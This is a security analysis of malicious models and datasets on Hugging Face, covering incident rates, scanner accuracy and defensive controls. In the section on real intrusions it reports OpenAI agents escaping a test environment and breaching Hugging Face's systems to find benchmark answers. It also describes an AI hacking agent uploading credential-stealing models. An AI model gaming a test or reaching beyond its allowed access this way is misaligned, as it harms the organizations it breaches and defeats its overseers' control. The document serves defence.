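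According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 20% of the models in JFrog's set opened a connection that let someone else control the computer. Even these are hard to classify. One of them connected to an address on a South Korean research network. Another account uploaded a near-copy, whose name resembled the first uploader's username, with a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog let the model connect from a decoy machine containing fake secrets, and the connection closed after a day without anyone sending a command. The model's author was quite possibly a researcher. Even so, anyone who loaded the model at work would have given a stranger control of the machine.

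JFrog's figure of 10 in 100 is consistent with Wood's impression in March 2024 that many of the malicious files on the hub came from bounty hunters and red teams. Some test files are easy to recognize, such as the six in nono31's *malicious-models-repo* that Hugging Face marks as unsafe. An automated count might record this as one malicious repository or six malicious files, while Düzgün's manual review would presumably have excluded it.

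Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports a later JFrog figure of 400, which still implies a rate about 18 times Düzgün's for GGUF. But the two figures measure different things. JFrog looked at formats that can run code while loading, and a company that checks uploads continuously can add up its findings over months or years, while Düzgün counted only what was online on one day.

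### Warnings and false alarms

The largest count comes from Protect AI, one of the companies that scan models for Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that Protect AI found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. Hugging Face had 3.27 million public repositories six months later, so the four million probably include several versions of some models, or models that have since disappeared.

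Scanners can report issues in harmless files. Kellas and colleagues describe a popular pickle model that finds names in English text. Hugging Face's scanner flags the file for using suspicious functions, but the researchers read the library's source code and established that the model requires them. The count of 51,700 models with reported issues therefore doesn't support The Next Web's headline that the repositories are "full of malware".

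False alarms are a problem in any search for something rare. Suppose a scanner flags every malicious repository and 1% of the harmless ones. On a hub with 3.27 million repositories, it would raise about 33,000 false alarms. If five repositories were malicious, about one warning in 6,500 would be correct. If 400 per million were malicious, or about 1,300 in total, one warning in 26 would be correct.

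The Next Web also reports that JFrog's scanner, which Hugging Face has added to its own checks, eliminated 96% of false positives. In the example, that would leave about 1,300 false alarms. Half of all warnings would then be correct at the higher rate, but only about one in 260 at the lower one. So even with a much better scanner, the number of warnings isn't a good estimate of the number of attacks.

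### Lookalike names

Some researchers count suspicious names instead of suspicious files. A 2025 conference paper, *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, is about typosquatting, which means registering a name that people could easily mistake for a well-known one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) includes the 2025 paper among earlier research on Hugging Face's security.

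A count of lookalike names can't simply be added to a count of malicious files, because many honest users convert a well-known model to another format and keep its name in the title. Mir2k did the same with malicious intent. But a misleading name can make a malicious file much more effective. In May 2026 a repository that imitated an OpenAI release became one of the most popular on Hugging Face, though it would add only one to a count of malicious repositories.

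### Downloads and victims

That repository showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, but HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls the count "likely artificially inflated". A high count attracts more users, which gives attackers a reason to fake it.

The title of Düzgün's article goes too far in calling the downloads of Düzgün's five models "2400+ Victims", although nobody has shown that the downloads were fake. Düzgün points out in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers the program infected. The models had 1,502 downloads at the time of the scan, 2,428 a day later and 2,807 when Faisal's article reported a new check on November 28. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who had read about the models.

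Many downloads of Mir2k's two models could not have caused an infection in the way Mir2k planned. People who downloaded a model before Mir2k changed the templates on November 26 got the hidden program but not the command that starts it. The models had 1,946 downloads by November 27, at least 1,020 of them by the time of the scan on November 26, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). People who downloaded a model after the change still had to run the command, and timdedid's models needed an agent with permission to run commands.

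The download count can also be too low. If a company copies a model into its own registry, Hugging Face may record one download even though dozens of machines load the copy. Disabling the repository doesn't remove the company's copy.

### What the rate means for one organization

Most Hugging Face users will probably never load a malicious model. A random sample of 1,000 GGUF repositories would have about a 2% chance of including at least one of the five. Users don't choose at random, though, and a company that gets its models from well-known developers had no reason to download any of the five.

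All five models came from unfamiliar accounts and were advertised as uncensored, so the risk is higher for people who download such models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags of this kind in July 2026. Five in 6,500 is about one in 1,300, so someone who tried 30 of these models at random would run roughly the same risk as someone who tried 1,000 ordinary GGUF models. The comparison is rough, because the number of uncensored models had probably grown by November. But an organization can learn more from which models its staff download than from the average for the whole hub.

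These rates also apply only to attackers who publish a file and wait for someone to find it. An intruder targeting a particular company needs only one malicious file, which would raise the rate for all of Hugging Face by 0.3 per million. A scan could easily miss that file, and even if it didn't, the results might not show who the target was.

The file may be somewhere that a scan of public repositories doesn't cover. Some employees kept models in private repositories under the company names that Wood had registered. In the IBM scenarios with tampered models, the intruder altered a model in the company's own storage. A low rate on the public hub is reassuring for someone choosing among its models, but it doesn't measure tampering with the models a company already has.

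## Incidents involving real intrusions and malware

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems using malicious datasets they had published on its public hub. This is the clearest documented case of a file on a public hub leading to an organization's private data, although the files were datasets rather than models.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

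When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The models were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. Credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files support the identification, because Hugging Face had already replaced the same credentials while responding to the breach.

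The agents got in through Hugging Face's workers, programs that open the datasets people publish and return parts of them, such as the first rows. On July 11 one agent published a dataset that made a worker return files from its own machine, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Later that day an agent used a template in a dataset's description to run commands on a worker. Hugging Face's disclosure describes two weaknesses that both allowed code to run, but OpenAI's later technical report says the first dataset only revealed files.

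The agents ran code on 41 workers and took full control of at least one underlying machine. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. One agent also altered a private code repository, but nobody merged the change and it never reached production.

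Hugging Face initially reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and was still checking whether customers were affected. It later identified five customer datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that this number covers only customer content, not everything the agents reached. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the company cut off their access on July 13.

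Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Fixing the flaws alone would have left the agents with working credentials. The company also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. July 11 was a Saturday, so a slow weekend response may have given the agents extra time.

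### From a dataset to a model

The flaw that let the agents run commands could also exist in software that loads models. The worker evaluated a stranger's template without restricting what it could do, and the template was written in Jinja, the language used for models' chat templates. One of the fake models JFrog found in November 2026 contained a chat template that tried to run code in a similar way. According to ThreatRoundup, the transformers library blocks this attempt by sandboxing templates, but servers that process templates with ordinary Jinja do not block it.

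The way in is less typical, because Hugging Face's workers open whatever people publish. That made q equal to 1, as in Wiz's test of the same company. A company whose pipeline automatically fetches and tests new models is in a similar position, but at most others an employee would first have to choose the malicious model.

What happened after the first worker depended on the credentials each agent could reach, which makes it more useful as evidence. One agent obtained only the temporary credentials of the machine it was on. It tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its stored secrets, but the cluster denied it access. Another agent used a worker's own account to read a stored credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which revealed about 54 clusters.

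The agents that carried out the attack were also unusually capable. They found and exploited previously unreported flaws, and Hugging Face's log of the attack had more than 17,000 entries. An ordinary criminal might not have got past the first worker.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The best evidence that a malicious model has run on a stranger's machines comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news article, that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. The attacker apparently targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors.

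The malicious part was custom model code, so it ran only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and a later version could break out of a container and take over the host.

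The main repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, but downloads don't show how many machines were infected. Two other findings are more informative. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Pluto's researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. The most likely explanation is that at least one stranger loaded the model on a cluster, though the machines could have been the attacker's own and the wallet could have had other sources of income.

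Antipov names no affected organization, and the attacker is known to have taken only computing time. But code that can install a miner can usually also read the credentials available to the process that loaded it, so owners of affected servers should replace those credentials. The known cases may overrepresent mining, because it keeps the processors busy and is therefore relatively easy to notice. An attacker who only copied a few keys would leave much less for an administrator to see.

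After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the campaign's first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. By October 31 Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy from another account was still online. Hugging Face's automated checks had missed the threat, an ordinary-looking Python script, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats.

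### Fake models that collected credentials

The models that JFrog reported on November 24, 2026 were closer to the attack at issue here, because they were designed to steal credentials from machines that run models. The first, a fake version of a small Llama model, contained code that collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, along with the token that a container uses to identify itself to its cluster.

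JFrog believes that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX built and uploaded the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the test published the agent's own OpenAI key and database password. This is the only theft JFrog could confirm.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and triggered no warning from Hugging Face. It searched for folders and database settings that seem to belong to one platform for running models. If so, the attacker was targeting a specific ML environment rather than anyone who downloaded the file. Hugging Face disabled both models the same day, and JFrog found no data from any other victim.

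The code sent what it collected to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's agents had similarly used a public dataset on the hub to exchange commands and results with the compromised workers. An ML environment often needs a connection to Hugging Face to download models. If the connection also allows uploads, blocking all unfamiliar servers would not stop this kind of theft.

### The lookalike of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

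The lookalike repository of May 2026 copied the name and description of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released. The copied description differed mainly in telling users to run a file from the repository. On Windows, the file downloaded a program that took screenshots and collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and settings for remote-access tools. Login cookies are especially useful against a company because a thief can sometimes use them to enter an account without a second proof of identity.

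Users followed instructions on a web page to run a program, much as the Mir2k campaign later relied on users to run a command. The attack didn't depend on any model format or loading library, and would work on any site where people share software. HiddenLayer found that the attackers shared a server with an earlier campaign involving a malicious npm package, so they may have treated Hugging Face as just another such site.

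The hub gave the repository an audience, as it reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours. Its likes were probably as inflated as its downloads, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

HiddenLayer does not name any victims, but it lists six repositories from another account that contained a nearly identical file. The repositories dated from April 24, so they may have been online for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer's May 7 warning.

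Some abuse of the hub has even less to do with models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces to promote fake video game cheats, and that one installer contained an information-stealing program. A company might reasonably block such pages, but this kind of abuse shouldn't count as an attack through model files.

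### Rapid7's very small model files

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes a Hugging Face account containing several PyTorch pickle files that, when loaded, downloaded and started a remote-control program for Linux. The program was built with VShell, a tool originally made for red teams. Suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have also used VShell, but copies circulate widely, so its presence doesn't identify the attacker.

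Two of the files were 495 bytes long and a third was about 1,600 bytes. A useful model is normally millions of times larger, so nobody who wanted a working model would have kept one. The attacker may have been testing the method, or may have planned to make a vulnerable server load the files directly. In the second case, Hugging Face would have been a convenient place to store the files, and the attack would not have depended on people finding them there.

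Hugging Face already displayed a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them, and current versions of PyTorch would not load them by default. Rapid7 does not report a victim or a removal date. The case shows only that someone prepared a working way to control a Linux machine through a model file.

### What the attackers obtained

| Case | What the code could take | Evidence of a victim | Time online |
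|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (dataset) | Credentials, private code and data | Confirmed by the victim and by OpenAI | Intruder inside for about 2.5 days |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Computing time, and in some versions control of the machine | Probable: mining income and nine machines | From September, with a copy still up on October 31 |
| JFrog's fake models | Credentials and cluster tokens | Only the attacker's own machine | Less than a day |
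| Privacy Filter lookalike | Passwords, cookies and wallets | None named | Probably about a day; related files possibly 13 days |
| Rapid7's files | Control of the machine | None named | Not published |

How long a malicious model stays online is a poor guide to the damage it can do. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, so a model that was online for only a day could be enough for a similar intrusion if the right machine loaded it.

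### Annual reports on how intruders get in

Mandiant's *M-Trends* and Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, two widely used annual reports, sort intrusions by broad entry routes, such as exploited vulnerabilities, stolen credentials and phishing, rather than by the kind of file involved. An intrusion through a model would probably be counted under a broader heading, making it hard to tell from these reports how common such intrusions are.

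The July breach illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's agents used access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, published malicious datasets, and exploited flaws in the software that processed those datasets. An analyst could reasonably record the entry route as stolen credentials or an exploited vulnerability, but a reader of either record would not learn that the attack involved an artifact on a public hub.

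The Privacy Filter lookalike could also be missing from the statistics if it led to a later intrusion. If it stole an employee's login cookie, and a criminal bought the cookie two months later and used it to enter the employer's network, investigators would see a login with stolen credentials. They might never learn that the theft began with a fake model on the employee's laptop.

The absence of a category would be more informative if investigators reliably noticed model files. If they found no malicious models in 500 intrusions and would have recognized any that were present, the true share of intrusions involving one would probably be below 0.6%. This follows from a standard rule that if an event is never observed, its rate is below about three divided by the number of cases, with 95% confidence. If investigators recognized only one malicious model in ten, the limit would rise to about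 6%, which would no longer be negligible.

The limit would also apply to all the organizations investigated, including those that never load a public model. If a fifth of the 500 loaded public models, the relevant sample would be 100 and their limit would be 3%, even if investigators recognized every case. Small incidents also rarely reach an outside investigator, since an administrator who finds a cryptocurrency miner after six minutes will probably just delete it.

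Even so, the lack of a separate category for model files is weak evidence that they are not yet a leading way into organizations. If they were behind a large share of serious breaches, investigators would have had strong reasons to report them separately. These cases alone therefore do not justify moving a limited security budget from preventing phishing and patching servers to securing model files.

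### How much of the path real cases confirm

Attackers have published models designed to take over the machines that load them. In the Qwen2 campaign, someone outside the attacker's control very probably loaded one, and its code ran. None of the model cases goes further than that. No named organization is known to have lost credentials or data in them, and no attacker is known to have moved from the first machine to a second.

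Only the July breach provides evidence of the later steps, in which attackers used stolen credentials to reach other clusters and private data. That evidence reasonably applies to models if the machine loading the model has similar access. Hugging Face's workers could reach the company's other clusters, but a server rented to try out small models may hold nothing valuable except its processors.

The evidence therefore lacks a case in which an organization traced a real theft of its data to a model that one of its own people or pipelines had loaded. Wood's authorized tests are the closest evidence for the first part of that path, gaining a foothold through a model. For criminals or spies, these incidents make that foothold probable and the rest of the path plausible but unconfirmed.

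## Which controls reduce the exposure

A defender can interrupt an intrusion through a model file when someone chooses the model, when a program loads it, when code inside it tries to reach data or credentials, and when its activity appears in the logs. Controls on choosing and loading reduce q, the chance that a tampered model's code runs in the ML environment. Limiting what the code can reach reduces the damage if it runs anyway, and also works against intruders who got in through phishing or a stolen password.

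### Approved sources and an internal mirror

The simplest control is a list of publishers whose models staff may use. A short list of well-known developers would have kept a company away from all five malicious models in Düzgün's scan and from the lookalike of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Reviewing requests for new publishers takes time, which will annoy a research team that tries several new models a week. The list has to name exact accounts rather than companies, because anyone can register an unclaimed company name on Hugging Face, as Adrian Wood did. The list doesn't help if an intruder takes over an approved account.

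An internal mirror is a server inside the organization that holds copies of approved models. Staff and automated jobs download from the mirror instead of the public hub, so a change on the hub doesn't reach them until someone copies the new version across. The mirror also gives the organization one place to check and convert files. It needs a lot of storage and someone to maintain it. That person also has to track removals from the hub, since a malicious model that the hub has deleted will stay on the mirror until someone deletes it.

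The protection depends on someone deciding what goes in. Many companies run a caching proxy, which fetches whatever a user requests and keeps a copy, so it lets a new malicious model through.

Intruders can also attack the mirror. Before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a flaw in an internal package proxy. Willison (2026) reports that the proxy was Artifactory, a widely used JFrog product, and that the release notes for a later version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Organizations should therefore update a mirror promptly and give it only the internet access it needs.

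### Pinning to an exact version

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody can realistically build a second file with the same hash. An organization can record the hash of a model it has accepted and refuse any file whose hash doesn't match.

A recorded hash shows only that a model file is the same one that was first accepted, so somebody has to examine that first copy in another way. Suppose a data scientist downloads a model on Monday and records its hash. On Thursday an attacker takes over the publisher's account and replaces the file. The replacement has a different hash, so the company's loading script rejects it. But if the attacker had tampered with the model the week before, the recorded hash would be that of the malicious file. Every later download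 would match, and the malicious code would run each time.

Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a system that keeps every past version, so users can pin a whole repository, including the weights, custom model code and chat template, to one revision. Someone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before November 26 would not have received the template with the harmful command, but the file would still have contained the hidden program.

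Pinning takes almost no effort to set up. Its main drawback is that corrections don't arrive automatically either, so somebody has to review and accept each new version. It also works only if the loading library applies the pin, which transformers has not always done for custom code. Checking the hashes of files already on the mirror doesn't depend on the library.

### Signatures

A cryptographic signature lets users distinguish a publisher's genuine new version from an attacker's replacement. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A recorded hash isn't enough, because both files have new hashes.

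OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for open-source security, describes a signing format for models called OMS. One signature covers a manifest that inventories the entire model. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model doesn't have to be repackaged. Publishers can sign with their company's existing keys or with Sigstore, a service that spares them from managing a long-lived key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore records signatures in a public log. The user checks that the signature belongs to an identity they trust and that the model hasn't changed since it was signed.

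Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs all the models in its NGC catalog when it publishes them. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle that would sign models automatically during upload. Automatic signing is convenient for publishers, but it gives little protection against a stolen account, since the hub would presumably sign the thief's upload too.

A valid signature doesn't make a model safe. The owner of a fake company account can sign malicious models with their own key, and the check will succeed unless the user knows which identity to expect.

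Signing is probably most useful for models that an organization trains or fine-tunes itself, like those the intruder altered in two of IBM's scenarios. If the training pipeline signed every finished model and the servers loaded only models with a valid signature, an intruder with write access to the storage would also need the signing key to get an altered model loaded. The organization therefore shouldn't keep the key on the training machines or in the same storage as the models.

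### Safetensors as a policy

Requiring staff to load weights only from safetensors files prevents attacks through pickle files, because the safetensors format has no instructions to run. This follows from the format itself, so no experiment is needed to show it. The rule also excludes models that aren't available in that format.

A rule against pickle files would exclude few popular new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The rule would exclude even fewer if some of those repositories also offer safetensors, as they may. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 45% of repositories in March 2025, but their figure included older repositories, so the two figures don't show that use of pickle fell. The excluded models could still be important, as the most popular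 pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The rule should apply to the files that staff load, not to whole repositories. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file recording the training settings. Running the model doesn't require that file, so a company can download the safetensors weights without it.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, an organization can convert it on an isolated machine, because the conversion may run hidden code. Models for tabular data, such as those built with scikit-learn, need a different solution. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that scikit-learn's documentation describes ONNX as the most secure way to save a model. But the paper also notes that many scikit-learn models can't be converted to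 ONNX and that the format is less suitable for further training.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's restricted loading, which refuses any function outside a short approved list, on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It blocked all the malicious ones but loaded only 157 of the benign ones, or 62.3%.

The restricted loader refused all 95 models from four libraries: flair (text processing), PyAnnote (speech processing) and two versions of YOLO (object recognition in images). It accepted every model from the other 12 libraries in the test. A team that uses one of those 12 may never notice the restriction, but a team that uses YOLO has to make exceptions from the start. PyTorch lets users add functions to the approved list, but they have to work out for themselves which functions are safe.

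The restriction itself has also had flaws, including the one that researchers disclosed in April 2025 and another that became public in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reports that the second flaw could let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory even in restricted mode and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes this flaw, which has a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Organizations that use restricted loading therefore still need to keep PyTorch up to date.

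Similar settings in other libraries have done worse. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras's safe mode and in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models that its developers describe as secure. Each flaw let a model run code while loading. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers later fixed the problem. The researchers' survey found that security-related names and claims make users trust these settings more than they should.

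### PickleBall: a loading policy for each library

PyTorch uses one approved list for every model, so the list fails completely for some libraries. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, generates a separate policy for each library by analyzing the library's source code. It creates the policy before opening the model file, so it never has to trust the file.

Suppose a library defines a type of model called Translator, which contains a tensor and a vocabulary, and rebuilds tensors with a function called read_weights. PickleBall lists the types and functions that a Translator file is allowed to use. It starts with Translator, adds the tensor and vocabulary types, then adds read_weights, and continues until it finds nothing new. If a malicious file tries to use the function that passes commands to the operating system, PickleBall blocks that function because no Translator needs it.

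The policy has separate lists of what a file may look up and what it may call. In the tests, the policies allowed files to look up between 767 and 1,816 names but to call only 61 to 64. The benign models called between two and 11 functions, so the policies were still looser than necessary.

When a file looks up a name outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something uses that object. Models often carry leftover training records that aren't needed for predictions, and this method lets such models load safely.

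The researchers tested PickleBall on the same 336 models, of which 252 were benign and 84 malicious. The benign models came from Hugging Face, covered 16 libraries and had at least 100 downloads a month each. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 (79.8%) of the benign ones. A benign model counted as loaded only if it also gave the same answer to a test input as it did without PickleBall.

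| Library | Benign models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall loaded nearly all flair models but still blocked most YOLO models. Many of the YOLO models referred to the same component by two names, only one of which was in the policy. The two MeloTTS models failed because they opened a second pickle file while running.

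PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is a little less impressive than it sounds. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that one of the 84 files contained no malicious code and another 23 did nothing harmful when run, for example because they only printed a message. The result is still encouraging, because PickleBall blocked these files for requesting unnecessary functions, which is also how it would block a serious attack. But none of the attackers were trying to evade PickleBall, and someone who was might try to do damage using only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule one out.

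PickleBall adds very little delay. Writing a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading took a median of 1.75% longer. The expertise it requires is a bigger obstacle. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked, and users need a new policy when a library changes. PickleBall is most attractive for a large organization that depends on a library such as flair and can't persuade its publishers to switch formats.

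### Refusing custom model code

None of these loading controls covers custom model code. Leaving trust_remote_code off prevents that code from running, and would have stopped the cryptocurrency miner in the fake Qwen2 models.

However, a default that every user can change is a weak control. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* warns that a platform's reputation or a high download count may lead people to overlook warnings or turn off protections for convenience. An organization can reject overrides of the default in code review and automated pipelines, and allow exceptions only for code that somebody has read and pinned to an exact revision.

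The rule delays the use of models with new designs until the common libraries support them. This may matter a lot to a research group but hardly at all to a company running an established model. The rule also depends on up-to-date libraries, because flaws in transformers and diffusers made it possible to bypass the setting in 2026.

### DITTO and the accuracy of scanners

A scanner can check files that the loading rules allow. Most scanners look for the names of dangerous functions, but harmless models use some of them too. For instance, YOLO models use Python's standard getattr function to find one of their own parts, and an attacker could use it to find something dangerous.

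DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to determine how a file uses each function. It uses the ML library's own loader to find the pickle data, then steps through the instructions without executing the risky ones. It records what each risky instruction would have done and discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 entries to 404. A language model then uses the record to assess whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

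The researchers tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, including most of PickleBall's dataset. It classified every file, detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones, or 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners.

These results depend heavily on the language model. The main test used a version of DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The files missed with GPT-4.1-nano were mostly harmless demonstrations, so the misses may partly reflect a different definition of malicious. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one such attempt the researchers describe, but a single case is too little testing to rely on.

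Two other studies from 2026 show how much the older scanners vary. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on files they had created, while Ali and Case used PickleBall's dataset. The table's error rates for the Qin and Lan studies cover only files on which the scanner returned a verdict.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | No verdict |
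|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% | Not reported |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 50.4% |
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 6.0% | 6.3% | Not reported |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% | 1.7% |
| Fickling | Ali and Case | 97.6% | 100% | Not reported |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
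| ModelAudit | Ali and Case | 2.4% | 36.1% | Not reported |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 0% | 92.3% | 0% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

ModelScan's perfect score in the study by Lan and colleagues is misleading because it returned a verdict on only half of the files. It identified 22 of the 70 malicious groups of files and returned no verdict on the other 48. A pipeline that accepts any file that doesn't trigger a warning would have let all 48 through, so pipelines should reject files that get no verdict.

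The rates for harmless files depend on which files the researchers chose. Lan and colleagues included many that use unusual but legitimate features, and the DITTO benchmark includes files that Hugging Face had wrongly marked as unsafe. False-alarm rates in practice may therefore be lower. At the DITTO benchmark's rates, a team that checked 500 harmless pickle models a year would get about 140 false alarms from PickleScan and three or four from DITTO. ModelScan would raise about 20 and give no verdict on another 100.

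Hugging Face's own labels should be treated with the same caution. Among the popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 files marked "unsafe" and judged all of them harmless after inspection. They also found 685 pickle files with no scan result.

Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, runs a model on an isolated machine and monitors its requests to the operating system. It flagged none of the 252 benign models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, mostly because those did nothing harmful during the test. It also found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41 and ModelAudit 93%, but this comparison favors ModelShield because ModelShield had selected the models. In a smaller sample, the older scanners together found eight malicious models, of which ModelShield caught five. ModelShield and the scanners catch different malicious models, so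 a hub or a large company has good reason to use both.

Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past scanners, so a file that passes a scan still needs the other checks.

### Isolated loading

If a malicious model gets through, the damage depends on the machine that first loads it. A team can load new models on a machine that holds no credentials or sensitive data and can't connect to other systems. Once a model has passed its checks, the team copies only the safetensors weights and the reviewed text files to the ML environment, so it doesn't copy any code that ran during the first load.

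When researchers tested shared platforms, their code got much less far on the ones that isolated it well, which is some direct evidence that isolation reduces exposure. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, because containers share parts of the host machine's software.

For a small team, a separate cloud account with nothing in it may be enough. The main drawback is the extra step, which people will skip if the isolated machine is slow or lacks a graphics processor. Isolation can't protect data that the model needs for its work. A hospital's model eventually has to read patient records, so the hospital still has to control what code runs with access to them.

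### Blocking outbound traffic

Code that can't contact an outside server can't easily receive instructions or send data away. An organization can block all outgoing connections from machines that load models, except the few those machines need.

Machines that load models should usually not be allowed to connect to the public hub, because attackers have used Hugging Face to receive stolen data. An internal mirror lets these machines get their models without that connection.

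Blocking addresses in one program protects much less than blocking them on the whole machine. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's analysis of the July breach, notes that Hugging Face's dataset service rejected addresses outside an approved list. The list worked, but the agents switched to other weaknesses in the same service, and the commands they later ran on the workers could reach public websites.

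Blocking internet access disrupts a lot of work at first, because notebooks routinely download packages and datasets. The organization also needs internal copies of these, and the servers that host them become a possible route out of the network, as OpenAI found.

### Cloud identity and credentials

Malicious code in a container can act as the host machine if it can reach the cloud provider's metadata service. Wiz used this weakness at Hugging Face in 2024, as did OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Blocking access to the service from containers that process models or datasets is a small change supported by unusually good evidence.

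Some programs need a cloud identity. Microsoft notes that containers running AI models have legitimate reasons to contact the metadata service, so administrators have to give each container its own identity with narrow permissions before blocking access to the host's identity.

The July breach also shows the difference narrow permissions make, because the same intruder encountered both strong and weak controls. According to Anzenna, the host machine's role allowed the agents to look around but denied every attempt to change something. Hugging Face's main database accepted connections only from approved systems, and two attempts to reach it failed. An internal database, however, relied on a permanent password, which the agents read from the worker they controlled.

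Administrators can replace such passwords with credentials that expire, perhaps after an hour, so that a thief who finds one the next day can't use it. Expiry is much less useful against malicious code that is still running, because that code can often request a new credential the same way the legitimate program does. Limiting what a credential can do therefore matters more than limiting how long it lasts. For example, a fine-tuning job's credential might let it read one dataset and write to one folder, and nothing else.

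Permissions that nobody uses are easy to remove. Microsoft found that 51% of the identities it observed for cloud programs were completely inactive. Identities in regular use are harder to restrict, because someone has to find out which permissions a job needs, and removing the wrong one may stop the job overnight.

Elastic also recommends giving each cluster its own identity instead of a shared administrator account, and setting rules that prevent clusters from starting containers with dangerous access to the host.

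### Keeping training data away from experiments

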